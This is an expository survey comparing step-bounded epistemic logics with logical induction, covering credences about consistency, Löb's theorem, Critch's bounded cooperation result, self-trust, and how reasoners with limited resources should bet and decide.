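The inductor's credence that arithmetic is consistent converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1. None of the theorems fixes this value, and Garrabrant and colleagues point out that it need not even be high. Mathematicians who are almost certain of consistency may find this odd. It happens because the axioms don't rule out "nonstandard" numbers, which are larger than all the ordinary ones. One of these could encode a supposed proof of a contradiction, and the deductive process never lists anything that excludes this possibility.

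The inductor assigns more sensible credences to finite versions of the claim. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the inductor's credence on day t that no contradiction has a proof of at most f(t) symbols converges to 1. Each of these claims is a theorem, since one can in principle check all the proofs up to that length, so the claims form a family like the previous one.

| Question | Step-bounded agent | When this holds | Logical inductor | When this holds |
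|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does p10 follow from p0 and ten conditionals (n = 5)? | She cannot reach p10 | Exactly, for these rules and any budget below 10 | Credence in p10 converges to 1 | In the limit, with no date |
| Is the Ack(t,t)-th digit of pi a 7? | She can reach neither answer | For every budget below the length of the shortest proof or refutation | Credence on day t converges to 0.1 | In the limit, if no fast method predicts the digits |
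| Is the t-th member of a family of theorems with ever longer proofs true? | She can reach only those whose proofs fit her budget | For every budget | Credence on day t converges to 1 | In the limit, with no date |
| Is Peano arithmetic consistent? | She can reach neither answer | For every budget, if arithmetic proves no falsehoods | Credence converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1 | In the limit, under the same condition |

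### The step-bounded reasoner inside a logical inductor

The two approaches are more closely related than the table suggests, because the deductive process in a logical inductor is a step-bounded reasoner. In their shorter 2017 paper, Garrabrant and colleagues compare this process to a theorem prover and describe the inductor's goal as anticipating what this "rote proof-search" will decide.

In the standard example, D_t contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most t characters. The 2016 paper treats the laws of logic as axioms, which leaves modus ponens as the only rule. A proof with at most t characters has fewer than t lines, so it applies modus ponens fewer than t times. The axioms therefore t-entail everything in D_t. The converse fails, because a proof with few steps can have very long lines.

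A limit on steps alone would not work here, because a deductive process must list a finite set each day. Peano arithmetic has infinitely many axioms, and an axiom takes no steps to derive, so a step limit would admit infinitely many theorems on day 1. Counting characters avoids this problem.

The character limit applies to each theorem separately, like the step limit in Bjerring and Skipper's semantics. The process lists every theorem with a short enough proof, however much total work this takes. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are about 10³⁴ strings of 20 characters to check. Like Drapkin and Perlis's agent, the process draws every inference within its reach, without selecting among them, and keeps every result.

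By provability induction, if the proof of the t-th theorem arrives on day f(t), the credences lead this reasoner by f(t) − t days once they have converged. This holds for every f, so giving the deductive process more time would not remove the need for credences. Suppose it could check proofs of up to g(t) characters on day t, where g is any computable function. Let the t-th sentence be "this sentence has no proof of g(t) characters or fewer". If it had such a proof, arithmetic could verify that proof and so refute the sentence, which would make arithmetic inconsistent. So no such proof exists. Arithmetic can confirm this by checking every string of up to g(t) characters, so the sentence is a theorem, but all its proofs are longer than g(t) characters. If g has a short program, these sentences are also quick to write down, so a logical inductor's credence in the t-th one on day t converges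 to 1, even though the process will not have proved it by then.

The credences in turn depend on the process. In the 2016 construction, the list of theorems affects the prices only through the traders' budgets, which don't count losses in worlds that the theorems exclude. Once the theorems imply p10, a trader can't lose by buying it, so its budget no longer limits the purchase, and its orders push the price up.

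### Exact limits and eventual guarantees

Step-bounded logic yields a definite claim for each n, whereas logical induction is guaranteed to be accurate only from some unspecified day onwards. Garrabrant and colleagues describe the latter as learning "in a timely manner".

Their theorem on finite perturbations shows that this implies little about any particular day. If two computable sequences of credences differ on only finitely many days, one is a logical inductor if and only if the other is.

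The proof turns a trader who exploits one sequence into a trader who exploits the other. The new trader uses the old trader's formulas, but replaces each price up to and including the last altered day with a fixed number, the price from the old trader's sequence. After that day, both traders make the same trades at the same prices, so their total wealth can differ only by a fixed amount from the earlier days. If one gains without limit while risking a limited amount, so does the other.

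Suppose someone asks a logical inductor today for its credence that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. The criterion permits any answer. If today is day 1,000, we can take any logical inductor, change its credence in this claim on day 1,000 to 0.999, and still have a logical inductor. The same is true of any finite list of questions on any finite number of days. Garrabrant and colleagues accept this, noting that a logical inductor may occasionally jump to a conclusion, such as certainty that Euclid's fifth postulate follows from the first four, but will always correct the mistake eventually.

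The theorem also implies that a good record over a finite time does not prove that a program is a logical inductor. Suppose we took a program with hopeless credences and replaced its first trillion days of output with a logical inductor's. The resulting program would not be a logical inductor, but nobody could tell it from one during those trillion days.

All this concerns the criterion, and a particular program may have better guarantees. The 2016 construction has a finite one, which follows from two bounds in its proof. Suppose the deductive process has settled a theorem φ by day s, and trader number k on the program's list buys one share of φ every day from then on. This trader never risks a loss, so a budget of $1 is enough, and in the version described earlier it has a weight of 1/2ᵏ⁺¹. The combined trader can't gain more than $1, and its other components can't lose more than $2, so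 this component can't gain more than $3. Without the weight, the trader can gain at most 3 × 2ᵏ⁺¹ dollars. It gains more than 10 cents on every day that the credence in φ is below 0.9, so there can be at most 60 × 2ᵏ such days after it starts trading.

This bound is hardly useful in practice. The list includes every possible program, so even a simple trader may have a large number. If k is 1,000, the bound is about 6 × 10³⁰² days. It also limits only the number of bad days, not when the last one comes. But it shows that the criterion is weak partly because it is so general.

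### Three measures of limited resources

The step budget n counts the rule applications in a derivation but not the work of finding it, so ⟨n⟩Bp is true as long as an n-step derivation exists. If ten inferences are possible at every point, there are 10²⁰ sequences of twenty inferences, and a reasoner who has to search for the right one may try a large share of them. A step budget of 20 could therefore describe either an expert who sees the derivation at once or a computer that has searched for years.

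Logical induction limits the traders to polynomial time, which determines which patterns the credences must eventually reflect. This limit restricts how running time grows over many days, but it sets no maximum for any single day. For example, a program that takes 10⁵⁰ × t steps on day t runs in polynomial time, although no computer could finish its first day's work.

Neither of these limits covers the inductor's own running time. A "day" is a stage in a list and could take any amount of time to compute. When Garrabrant and colleagues write that a logical inductor outpaces deduction, they mean that its credences are accurate on day t, before the proof arrives on day f(t). This does not imply that a computer running the inductor would finish sooner than one searching for the proof.

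A logical inductor would often take longer to price a claim about a program's output than the program would take to run. Suppose a program takes 2ᵗ steps on input t, and we want to know whether its output is 0, 1 or 2. On day t the inductor has to find prices at which the combined trader gains at most 1/2ᵗ dollars, which may require prices accurate to about 1/2ᵗ. Even if the traders order shares in only ten sentences, there are about 2¹⁰ᵗ lists of such prices to search, far more than the 2ᵗ steps needed to run the program.

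A logical inductor can still get ahead of direct calculation in real time, because provability induction holds however long the proofs are. Let r(t) be the number of machine steps that the inductor needs to reach the end of day t, and consider a program that runs for 2 to the power r(t) steps on input t. Claims about the program's output are still quick to write down. For large t, the inductor would reach a credence near 1 long before anyone could finish running the program. So the inductor is faster only when the calculation takes more steps than the inductor itself, which takes an extremely large number.

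### Asymptotic results and real agents

A natural objection is that asymptotic results give no information about real agents. A person or computer answers only finitely many questions, and the theorem on finite perturbations shows that the criterion is compatible with any finite set of answers. Mercier and colleagues raise a similar objection to credences that converge at an unknown rate.

Garrabrant and colleagues reply that logical inductors "are not intended for practical use". They compare their algorithm to Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction from the 1960s, in which an ideal predictor considers every computable hypothesis about a sequence of observations and gives simpler ones more weight. No program can do this, but statistics and machine learning now commonly use its basic method of consulting many experts, rewarding accurate ones and penalising complicated ones. They hope that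 logical induction will play a similar role for reasoning about logical facts. They also expect designers to build more reliable systems if they can relate their shortcuts to an algorithm that provably behaves well, as some machine-learning methods approximate Bayesian inference.

The comparison with Bayesian inference is only partly apt. Given a prior and some evidence, Bayes' theorem yields a definite answer, so we can measure an approximation's error. We can't do this with the logical induction criterion, because it doesn't determine what a credence should be on any given day. A designer therefore can't use it to judge whether a credence of 0.3 in some conjecture today is too low.

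The criterion can, however, rule out methods. A program fails it by always giving new theorems a credence of 0.60, or by ignoring a fast pattern until it has a proof of each instance. The trader who started with $6 shows why the first failure matters. Both defects are permanent, and a designer could look for them without running the program. The proofs also suggest a finite test, in which a designer runs some chosen traders against a method for a thousand days and measures how much they win. The result would depend on the choice of traders, but it would be evidence about the method's actual performance. The objection therefore seems right about individual credences but wrong about the methods that produce them.

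Step-bounded logic avoids this objection, but its exact claims apply to a real reasoner only if that reasoner follows the rules the modeller chose.

### Questions with and without a procedure

The four questions also differ in whether anyone knows a procedure that would answer them. A known calculation would settle the chain, the digit and the family of theorems, and the only obstacle is the amount of computation required. Many practical questions are like this. For example, someone who intercepts a message encrypted with a 128-bit key can in principle recover it by trying all 3.4 × 10³⁸ keys. By contrast, no proof from the axioms of arithmetic will settle whether those axioms are consistent, and nobody knows whether the twin prime conjecture has a proof or a refutation.

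If there is a known procedure for settling the question, some finite number of steps is enough for a step-bounded agent, and one can often estimate that number in advance. Without a known procedure, she can't tell whether more steps would help.

The distinction matters even more for logical induction. The theorems about calibration and pseudorandom sequences apply only to sentences that the theory decides. The proof that no program can compute convergence dates depends on sentences of unknown status, because such a program would reveal whether an arbitrary sentence is a theorem. This obstacle disappears for sentences that come with a procedure, because one can calculate how long the procedure will take, and a reasoner that adopts its result will be right from then on.

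This suggests restricting the inductor to sentences that the deductive process has already shown to be decidable. The restriction would not make the existing algorithm any faster, but it might allow other algorithms with known rates of convergence. However, general claims are often the quickest way to establish particular ones. For example, the theorem that n objects have n! orderings lets us count the orderings of 100 objects with 99 multiplications instead of listing about 10¹⁵⁸ of them. A reasoner that had no credence in a general claim until someone showed it to be decidable would lose some of these shortcuts while the claim was still a conjecture.

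Claims that a program will eventually halt fall in between. If the program halts, running it will prove that it does, but if it never halts, there may never be a proof. When a program never halts and the theory can't prove that it never halts, a logical inductor's credence that it halts stays above 0 in the limit. Yet Garrabrant and colleagues prove that for any computable function f, the inductor's credence on day t that the program halts within f(t) steps converges to 0. The inductor never rules out that the program will eventually halt, but it comes to assign almost no probability to halting within any computable time bound, which is what matters for most practical purposes.

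## What can each kind of reasoner conclude about its own and others' reasoning?

A reasoner with limited time needs beliefs about its own thinking. Someone who has spent an hour looking for a proof should know that she has not found one and have a view about how far to trust her eventual answer. She may also need to predict what other people will work out. Step-bounded logics and logical induction both allow such beliefs, and both must avoid the paradoxes that arise when a reasoner thinks about itself.

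### Knowing what one has not derived

Many epistemic logics assume negative introspection, meaning that an agent who does not know A knows that she does not know it. This is a heavy demand on an agent who knows every consequence of what she knows, because to find out that she does not know A, she would have to establish that A does not follow from what she knows. As Drapkin and Perlis note, no general method can determine whether an agent who reasons in predicate logic (the logic of "every" and "some") will ever prove a given sentence.

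A question about what a reasoner has derived is much easier to answer if it specifies a time. An agent in a step logic has a finite list of beliefs at each step, so it can search the list to check whether it has derived A by then. A suitable rule would add "I had not derived A by step i" at step i+1 if A was not on the list at step i. Infinitely many sentences are missing from any finite list, so a modeller would have to restrict the rule to sentences that the agent has some reason to ask about.

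An agent's belief that it has not derived A needs a date because reasoning takes time. Suppose the agent looks for A at step 40 and does not find it. It reaches this conclusion at step 41, when it may have just derived A. If so, it would have to withdraw "I have not derived A", but "I had not derived A by step 40" would still be true.

In SL0, the step logic described earlier, only the theorist can prove that the agent has not derived something, because the agent has no beliefs about itself or the time. Drapkin and Perlis outline a series of richer logics, up to SL7, whose agent uses predicate logic, represents itself and the time, and can retract beliefs. Their 1986 paper leaves the details to later work. They want an agent to be able to tell whether it has nearly solved a problem or barely begun, but they see a risk that it will take too long to deduce that the problem will take too long.

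### Why a theory cannot prove that its theorems are true

An agent can check a list to see what it has derived, but not to find out whether its future conclusions will be true. An agent that reasons in a theory T, such as Peano arithmetic, might want to establish in advance that whatever T proves is true. No consistent theory that includes basic arithmetic can prove this about itself.

By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, T cannot prove "if T proves 0=1, then 0=1". Since T refutes 0=1, this statement amounts to the claim that T is consistent. Löb's theorem (1955) extends the result to every sentence p. T proves "if T proves p, then p" only if T proves p.

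*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) illustrates Löb's theorem with the Riemann hypothesis. Suppose the hypothesis is false, though nobody knows this. If arithmetic could prove the claim "if arithmetic proves the Riemann hypothesis, then the hypothesis is true", then by Löb's theorem it would also prove the hypothesis, even though the hypothesis is false.

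The proof uses a sentence ψ that is equivalent to "if T proves ψ, then p". Gödel's methods guarantee that there is one. Assume that T proves "if T proves p, then p". Then:

1. Suppose T proves ψ. T then also proves the equivalent sentence "if T proves ψ, then p". It proves "T proves ψ" as well, because it can check the proof. By modus ponens, T proves p, and by the assumption p is true.
2. T can carry out step 1 itself, so T proves "if T proves ψ, then p". This is equivalent to ψ, so T proves ψ.
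3. T can check that proof too, so it proves "T proves ψ". With the sentence from step 2, this gives p.

### Proofs of at most k symbols

The situation changes if we replace "T proves p" with "T proves p in at most k symbols". Only finitely many strings have at most k symbols, so T can prove of each one whether it is a proof of p. If one is, then T proves p and therefore also "if p has a proof of at most k symbols, then p". If none is, T proves that p has no such proof, and the conditional follows. So T can prove each instance of this limited self-trust, although the proof may be enormous.

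What T cannot usually have is a single proof that covers every k. Critch's theorem concerns this case. Let p(k) be a claim about the number k, and let f be a computable function that grows fast enough. If T proves

for every k, if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) symbols, then p(k),

then there is a number K such that T proves p(k) for every k above K. The claim may be different for each k, which is why Critch calls the theorem parametric.

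How fast f must grow depends on how much longer a proof becomes when T must prove that the proof exists. Critch argues that for practical theorem provers the length should increase by at most a constant factor. In that case, f only has to grow faster than the logarithm of k. The logarithm appears because writing k in binary takes about log₂ k digits, so applying a general proof to k = 1,000,000 adds about 20 digits.

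The proof follows Löb's and keeps track of lengths. It uses a function g that grows faster than log k but more slowly than f, and a sentence ψ(k) equivalent to "if ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) symbols, then p(k)". Any such proof of ψ(k) can be turned into a proof of p(k) in T. For large k, the resulting proof has fewer than f(k) symbols, so the assumption gives p(k). T therefore proves, in one general proof, that ψ(k) holds for all large k. Applying this proof to a particular k takes only about log k more symbols, which is less than g(k) once k is large. So ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) symbols, and p(k) follows.

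### Two programs that cooperate

Critch applies the theorem to the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players either cooperates or defects. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each player does better by defecting no matter what the other does, so the standard prediction for a single round is that both defect.

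In Critch's version, the players are programs that can read each other's code. The program FairBot, with limit k, searches all proofs of up to k symbols for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If the opponent always cooperates, there is a short proof that it will, so FairBot cooperates as long as k is large enough to include that proof.

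The outcome is less obvious when FairBot plays a copy of itself. Each program cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will, so it seems that both searches must fail and both programs must defect. Critch reports that dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists all either guessed that both would defect or gave an invalid argument for cooperation.

FairBot and its copy cooperate when k is large. Let p(k) be "FairBot with limit k cooperates with its copy". If p(k) has a proof of at most k symbols, FairBot finds it and cooperates, which makes p(k) true. T can prove this from the code as a single statement about all k, so by Critch's theorem, with f(k) = k, T proves p(k) for every k above some K. If T is consistent, the programs do cooperate for these k, because otherwise T could refute p(k) by computing their outputs.

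FairBot is also hard to exploit, because if T is consistent, FairBot cannot find a proof that a defecting opponent cooperates. Critch proves that two different programs will cooperate if each cooperates when it finds a proof that the other cooperates, and both limits are large enough. Each limit must also grow with the length of the opponent's code, because proofs about longer programs tend to be longer. By contrast, a program that Moshe Tennenholtz described in 2004 cooperates only with exact copies of itself, so an extra comment in the opponent's code makes it defect.

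Critch argues that a FairBot cannot gain by defecting at the last moment, even if the two programs run in separate rooms and print their answers simultaneously. Neither printout affects the other in that case, so switching to defection would seem to raise the payoff from 2 to 3. But FairBot cooperates only after finding a proof of what its opponent will print, and a program that was going to defect would have no such proof.

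A more serious limitation is how long the search can take. The theorem limits the length of the proofs, but the number of strings to search grows exponentially with k, and Critch does not calculate K. So the result establishes what bounded programs can do in principle, but not how large a designer must make the limit.

### A logical inductor's beliefs about itself

Epistemic logics usually describe beliefs about beliefs with special operators for "knows" or "believes". Garrabrant and colleagues point out that a logical inductor doesn't need these operators, because arithmetic can describe the program that computes its credences. The inductor can therefore assign credences to sentences about its own credences.

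Let φ_t be a quickly computable sequence of sentences, and consider the claim "my credence in φ_t on day t is above 0.7". Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the inductor learns to judge such claims correctly. If its credence in φ_t is 0.75 on all late days, its credence in the claim converges to 1, and if it is 0.65, to 0. The theorem gives no guarantee when the credence is within a tiny margin of 0.7, but that margin can shrink towards zero over time. The theorem is an approximate version of Hintikka's principle that someone who knows something also knows that she knows it. A step-logic agent can check its beliefs exactly by reading its list, whereas the inductor has to learn the pattern and may be wrong about itself on any particular day.

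The margin allows the inductor to handle versions of the liar paradox ("this sentence is false"). Let χ_t be equivalent to "my credence in χ_t on day t is below 0.8". χ_t is false if the inductor is confident in it and true if the inductor is doubtful. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the credence in χ_t on day t converges to 0.8. If it did not converge, a trader could keep profiting by buying when the price was clearly below 80 cents and selling when it was clearly above, as with the 50-cent sentence earlier. The same result holds for any other threshold p strictly between 0 and 1.

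The credence gets so close to 0.8 that no fast trader can predict which side it will fall on. The proportion of true sentences among the χ_t also repeatedly comes arbitrarily close to 0.8. An agent that could only accept or reject each sentence would be wrong every time.

The inductor can also form beliefs about what it will think later. Its expectation of a quantity is roughly the average of the possible values, weighted by its credences in them. "No expected net update" is the theorem that, for any quickly computable sequence of sentences φ_t and any later day f(t) that is not too hard to compute, the inductor's credence in φ_t on day t approaches its day-t expectation of its credence in φ_t on day f(t) as t grows. For example, if it gives equal credence to ending up at 0.9 and at 0.3, its current credence should be about 0.6.

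A Bayesian reasoner who expects to learn new facts about the world assigns a claim the same probability now that it expects, on average, to assign later. A logical inductor eventually learns to do this even when all it expects to do is think for longer. Good's evolving probabilities had no such rule, so a chess player could call a position 70% likely to be a win while expecting to call it 40% likely in an hour.

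Self-trust is the plausible principle that if the inductor learned its later credence in φ would be above 0.95, its credence in φ now should be at least 0.95. The principle fails if stated without restrictions. Let φ_t be equivalent to "my credence in φ_t on day f(t) will be below 0.5". Given that its credence on that day will be at least 0.5, the inductor should now give φ_t a credence of 0, because φ_t would be false, but unrestricted self-trust would require a credence of at least 0.5.

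Garrabrant and colleagues avoid the problem by replacing the sharp condition "above 0.5" with a weight that rises gradually with the later credence, say from 0 at 0.50 to 1 at 0.51. This limits how precisely the condition can depend on the later credence. They prove that, in the limit, if the weight is counted as 0 whenever φ_t is false, its expected value is still at least 0.5 times the expected value of the original weight.

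This is compatible with the paradoxical sentence. The later credence in φ_t will be extremely close to 0.5, so the weight is almost 0 and the theorem requires almost nothing. If the weight instead rises from 0 to 1 as the later credence goes from 0.48 to 0.49, the weight is 1 and the theorem requires a current credence of at least about 0.48. The inductor's credence of about 0.5 also meets this requirement.

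None of this conflicts with Löb's theorem, because the inductor only comes to expect that its later credences will be accurate and does not prove it.

### Testing both on consistency

We can compare the two approaches on the claim Con(k), that T has no proof of a contradiction with at most k symbols. This is the limited self-trust described above, with 0=1 as p, so T can prove each instance. The question is how long the shortest proof must be.

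Pudlák (2016), in *Incompleteness in the finite domain*, traces the question to Harvey Friedman. In 1979 Friedman proved that the length must be at least k^ε for some constant ε > 0, and asked whether a polynomial in k is enough. Pudlák showed in 1986 that it is. Later work raised the lower bound to a constant times k/(log k)² for proof systems that let one name an object with a given property and use that name in the proof.

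These proofs are much longer than the statements they prove. If k is 10¹⁰⁰, writing k in Con(k) takes only a few hundred binary digits. By the improved bound, ignoring the constant factor, a proof of Con(k) needs about 10⁹⁵ symbols, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

The upper bound is still much smaller than the exponentially many symbols needed to check every string. *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Nondeterministic Complexity and Related Classes* (2026) attributes the difference to a partial truth predicate, which defines truth within T for sentences of limited complexity. T can then prove that the axioms in a short proof are true and that each rule preserves truth, so the proof can't end in 0=1.

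The lower bound also implies Gödel's second theorem. If T proved that Con(k) holds for every k, it could prove each instance by substituting a number, which takes only about log k extra symbols. For large k, the resulting proof would be shorter than the lower bound allows.

A reasoner who can search proofs only up to a certain length can therefore rule out contradictions only up to a limited length, which under the improved bound grows only slightly faster than the reasoner's own limit. Things may be worse for someone who accepts only a weaker theory than T. *The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) describes a sceptic who doubts reasoning about very large numbers but trusts some weak system. Pudlák and others conjecture that proofs of Con(k) in such a system must be longer than any polynomial in k. If so, any proof she could read would rule out only contradictions much shorter than the proof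 itself, and she might still think it worth searching for a contradiction. Nobody has proved the conjecture, and Pudlák notes that a proof would also establish P ≠ NP, the unproved claim that some problems whose solutions are quick to check are not quick to solve.

These bounds do not apply to a logical inductor's credences. For any computable function f, its credence in Con(f(t)) on day t converges to 1, because these sentences are theorems that are quick to write down, however long their proofs. If f grows fast, the inductor is nearly certain of the later sentences long before the deductive process proves them.

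The inductor can even learn to trust theories stronger than its own. For example, an inductor that receives theorems of Peano arithmetic comes to believe Con(f(t)) for standard set theory, if set theory is consistent. *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (2017) discusses Pudlák's related conjecture that T has no polynomial-length proofs of Con(k) for the theory formed by adding to T the axiom that T is consistent. If he is right, the proofs are too long for a reasoner with a moderate budget, but the inductor's credences still converge to 1.

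These results are less impressive than they sound, as Garrabrant and colleagues admit, because a program that treats every theory as consistent until it finds a contradiction would also accept all these sentences. An inductor differs from this naive program in how it handles inconsistent theories. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, but arithmetic cannot prove this in general. Let the t-th theory be arithmetic plus the axiom "the slow program outputs 1 on input t". Each of these theories is inconsistent, but finding the contradiction may require running the slow program for a very long time. The naive program treats each theory as consistent until then, whereas the inductor's credence on day t that the t-th theory is inconsistent converges to 1 as t grows.

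The inductor's confidence in arithmetic shouldn't persuade the sceptic, though. The theorem that the inductor's credences in Con(f(t)) converge to 1 assumes that arithmetic is consistent, so it can't be independent evidence of that consistency.

### Reasoning about other reasoners

A logical inductor treats another reasoner like any other program. If a fast method generates questions that a slow theorem prover will eventually answer "yes", and each answer can be verified in arithmetic, the inductor learns to predict those answers before the prover finishes.

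Drapkin and Perlis give an example of what can go wrong without a sense of time. Two agents must find out whether C is true, and each can derive C. Each works out that the other can derive C, wrongly assumes that the other has already done so, and stops working. In the notation used earlier, the agents confuse ⟨n⟩BC, the ability to reach C in n steps, with BC.

The same distinction matters in a puzzle that Drapkin and Perlis adapt from John McCarthy. A king has three white cards and two black ones, and puts one behind each of three advisers, who sit in a row. The adviser at the back sees the other two cards, the one in the middle sees only the front adviser's, and the front adviser sees none. They have 30 minutes to work out the colours of their own cards. After 29 minutes of silence, the front adviser announces that his card is white.

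The front adviser reasons that if the back adviser had seen two black cards, he would have known his own was white and said so. He did not, so at least one of the other two cards is white. If the front card were black, the middle adviser would then have concluded that his own was white and said so. He did not, so the front card is white. This argument depends on how long the others take to think. After only ten seconds of silence, the front adviser could conclude little, because the middle adviser might still be reasoning. In their 1986 paper, Drapkin and Perlis want a step logic that can represent such reasoning, but they do not yet have one.

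The front adviser's argument also requires him to think about what the middle adviser concludes about the back adviser. Arthaud and Rinard (2023), in *Depth-bounded Epistemic Logic*, limit this nesting instead of time. "It is raining" has depth 0, "Anna knows that it is raining" has depth 1, and "Ben knows that Anna knows that it is raining" has depth 2. Each agent has its own depth and can know only sentences of that depth or less. Negative introspection then holds only in a weaker form, in which an agent who does not know a sentence knows that she does not know it if her depth exceeds the sentence's.

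Arthaud and Rinard apply this to the muddy children puzzle. In a group of children, m have mud on their foreheads. Each child sees the others' foreheads but not her own. Their father announces that at least one child is muddy, then repeatedly asks whether anyone wants to go and wash. If all the children reason perfectly, the muddy ones realise that they are muddy after he has repeated the question m − 1 times.

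With two muddy children, Anna and Ben, Anna thinks that if she were clean, Ben would see no mud and know at once that he was the muddy one. He doesn't respond, so she must be muddy. With a third muddy child, Cara, Anna has to imagine Ben making this argument about Cara, and each further child adds another level of imagined reasoning.

Arthaud and Rinard prove that a child must have a depth of at least m − 1, and know that she does, to solve the puzzle in this way. The bound comes from a rule that hearing an announcement reduces an agent's depth by the depth of the announcement. "Ben does not know that he is muddy" has depth 1, and Anna must hear m − 1 such announcements. This leaves her with a depth of at least 0, which is enough to know that she is muddy.

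They also give a sufficient condition, which adds requirements about the other children. With three muddy children, it is enough for Anna to know that she has a depth of at least 2 and that Ben knows he has a depth of at least 1. If Ben might be unable to follow the argument, she could not learn anything from his silence.

An agent whose depth is too small for an announcement does not process it and keeps her depth. Arthaud and Rinard reject a simpler rule that reduces everyone's depth, because under it a child who starts with depth 0 would know nothing after two announcements, not even logical truths.

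Arthaud and Rinard limit nesting, not inference steps, so their agents still know everything that follows by modus ponens from what they know. Even an agent of depth 0 knows every tautology that doesn't mention knowledge, including some with hundreds of variables that no known method can check quickly. She is therefore logically omniscient within her depth, and the collapse argument applies to her in full.

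Conversely, a step budget doesn't directly limit nesting. An agent with a budget of one step can believe a sentence with a hundred nested "knows" if it is already on her list. With 100 muddy children, the argument repeats much the same reasoning 99 times, so a budget of some thousands of steps would probably be enough, but an agent limited to depth 50 could not solve the puzzle however long she thought. A model can also limit more than one resource. Arthaud and Rinard cite 2008 work by Natasha Alechina and colleagues, whose agents have limits on both how many sentences they can believe at once and how deeply those sentences can nest.

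## How should a reasoner act when its budget runs out?

Suppose an agent can buy a ticket for $3 that pays $10 if a mathematical sentence φ is true. She has to decide now, without having proved or refuted φ. Buying gains $7 if φ is true and loses $3 if it is false. Declining gains and loses nothing.

### Choosing with and without a credence

A step-bounded agent who had derived φ would buy the ticket, and one who had derived "not φ" would decline. The logic doesn't determine what an agent who has derived neither should do. She needs an extra rule for choosing in ignorance, and the obvious candidates lead to different choices.

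Under worst-case choice, she compares the worst outcome of each option. Buying could lose her $3 and declining can't lose her anything, so she declines. She would also decline at a price of one cent. If someone offered her $9.99 to issue such a ticket, she would refuse, because she might lose a cent.

Another rule minimises her largest possible regret, where regret is the gap between what she gets and the most she could have got. If she buys and φ is false, her regret is $3. If she declines and φ is true, it is $7. So she buys, as she would at any price below $5, whatever φ is about. This is bad advice if φ is "the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7", since only about one such ticket in ten pays out.

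Suppose a bet costs $3 and pays $10 if φ is true. An agent with credence p in φ expects to gain 10p − 3 dollars by buying it, so she should buy when p is above 0.3. With credence 0.5 she expects to gain $2, and with credence 0.1 she expects to lose $2.

The advice is only as good as the credence. Demski's 2012 program starts every sentence at 0.5, which leads to the same purchases as the regret rule. A logical inductor's 0.5 may instead reflect many similar sentences, about half of which turned out to be true. But the logical induction criterion permits any credence on any particular day, so meeting it is no reason to trust today's credence. If the inductor buys one ticket a day on unpredictable sentences, half of them true, its average gain will approach $2 per ticket, but there is no limit on how many bad purchases it may make first.

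In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer state that no theory can tell us in practice at what odds to bet on Goldbach's conjecture with our colleagues. They don't argue for this at length, but it seems right, because a single bet gives the agent nothing to learn from. The best evidence for a credence in a sentence φ is how well the program that produced it has done on similar sentences.

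### Bookmakers with limited knowledge

Dutch book arguments are the usual way to show that credences are defective without waiting for a track record. Suppose the agent would buy a ticket on φ for $3 and sell a ticket with the same payout on "not not φ" for $2. A bookmaker who takes both offers gains $1 whether or not φ is true.

The classical bookmaker may use any logical fact, and so would win even if proving the two sentences equivalent took a million lines.

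Hacking limited the bookmaker to what the agent knows. Skipper and Bjerring quote his remark that the classical theory uses the Dutch book "to club a man into reasoning" and that there may be a better club. Under his version, an agent who has not found a million-line proof does not count as irrational. Eells objected that the same is then true of an agent who has never noticed that φ and "not not φ" are equivalent.

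A natural compromise is a bookmaker who can make one simple inference. This turns out to be as demanding as the classical version, by an argument that Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, give about credences in general. Take a chain of sentences A1, A2, …, Ak in which each obviously entails the next. To be safe from every such bookmaker, the agent must never have less credence in a sentence than in the one before it:

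q(A1) ≤ q(A2) ≤ … ≤ q(Ak).

So her credence in Ak can't be lower than her credence in A1, however long the chain. If her credence drops along the chain, it drops at some single link, and a bookmaker who looks at that link can exploit the drop. Elga and Rayo conclude that requiring a credence function to respect all obvious entailments also requires it to respect some that are not obvious. This is the collapse argument applied to credences instead of beliefs.

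Credences leave slightly more room than beliefs for doubting remote consequences. If an agent's credence falls from 0.99 to 0.5 over a thousand steps, each drop can be smaller than 0.0005, so a bookmaker would gain less than half a cent per step on a $10 ticket. A standard that ignored losses this small would allow this decline but still rule out buying a ticket at $3 and selling it at $2. Elga and Rayo do not pursue this option.

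In logical induction, polynomial-time traders act as the bookmakers. One of them may collect the sure dollar on φ and "not not φ" a hundred times, but not forever. The chain argument therefore constrains the credences only in the limit, not when any particular bet is made.

### Information available for some purposes only

Elga and Rayo want a decision theory for people who are not logically omniscient. In their main example, Professor Moriarty will explode a bomb unless John Watson solves a hard logic problem by noon, which is seconds away. Moriarty has accidentally left the answer on a note, which Watson could read with a tiny effort. Surely he may look, but standard decision theory gives him credence 1 in the right answer from the start, so on that theory looking would be wasted effort.

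If we drop the requirement of coherence, Watson can be unsure of the answer, but his options become hard to describe. Suppose someone has to press a piano key with her left hand. "Use the second finger from the left" and "use the fourth finger from the right" describe the same act. If her credences are incoherent, she may expect different results under the two descriptions, and the theory has to specify which one counts. The same problem arises with the $3 ticket, because an agent with credence 0.5 in φ and 0.2 in "not not φ" expects to gain $2 under one description and to lose $1 under the other. Elga and Rayo insist that any such theory must settle which description counts, though they do not claim that this is impossible.

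Elga and Rayo propose giving the agent several credence functions, each coherent, for use in different situations. They motivate this with two people trying to complete a six-letter crossword entry that ends in MT. Both know how to spell "dreamt", and both would say yes if asked whether it is an English word ending in MT, but only one manages to fill in the blanks. Elga and Rayo suggest that both have the information, but only one can access it for that purpose. In their proposal, an access table lists the agent's possible situations with a credence function for each, and she should maximise expected utility using the credences for the situation she is in.

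Each credence function can be coherent and still allow uncertainty about logic, because it assigns probabilities to sets of possible worlds, and in some of those worlds words like "and" do not have their usual meaning. A competent agent rules out such worlds for the sentences she is attending to, but not for all sentences at once. The chain argument doesn't apply, because no single credence function has to satisfy every link.

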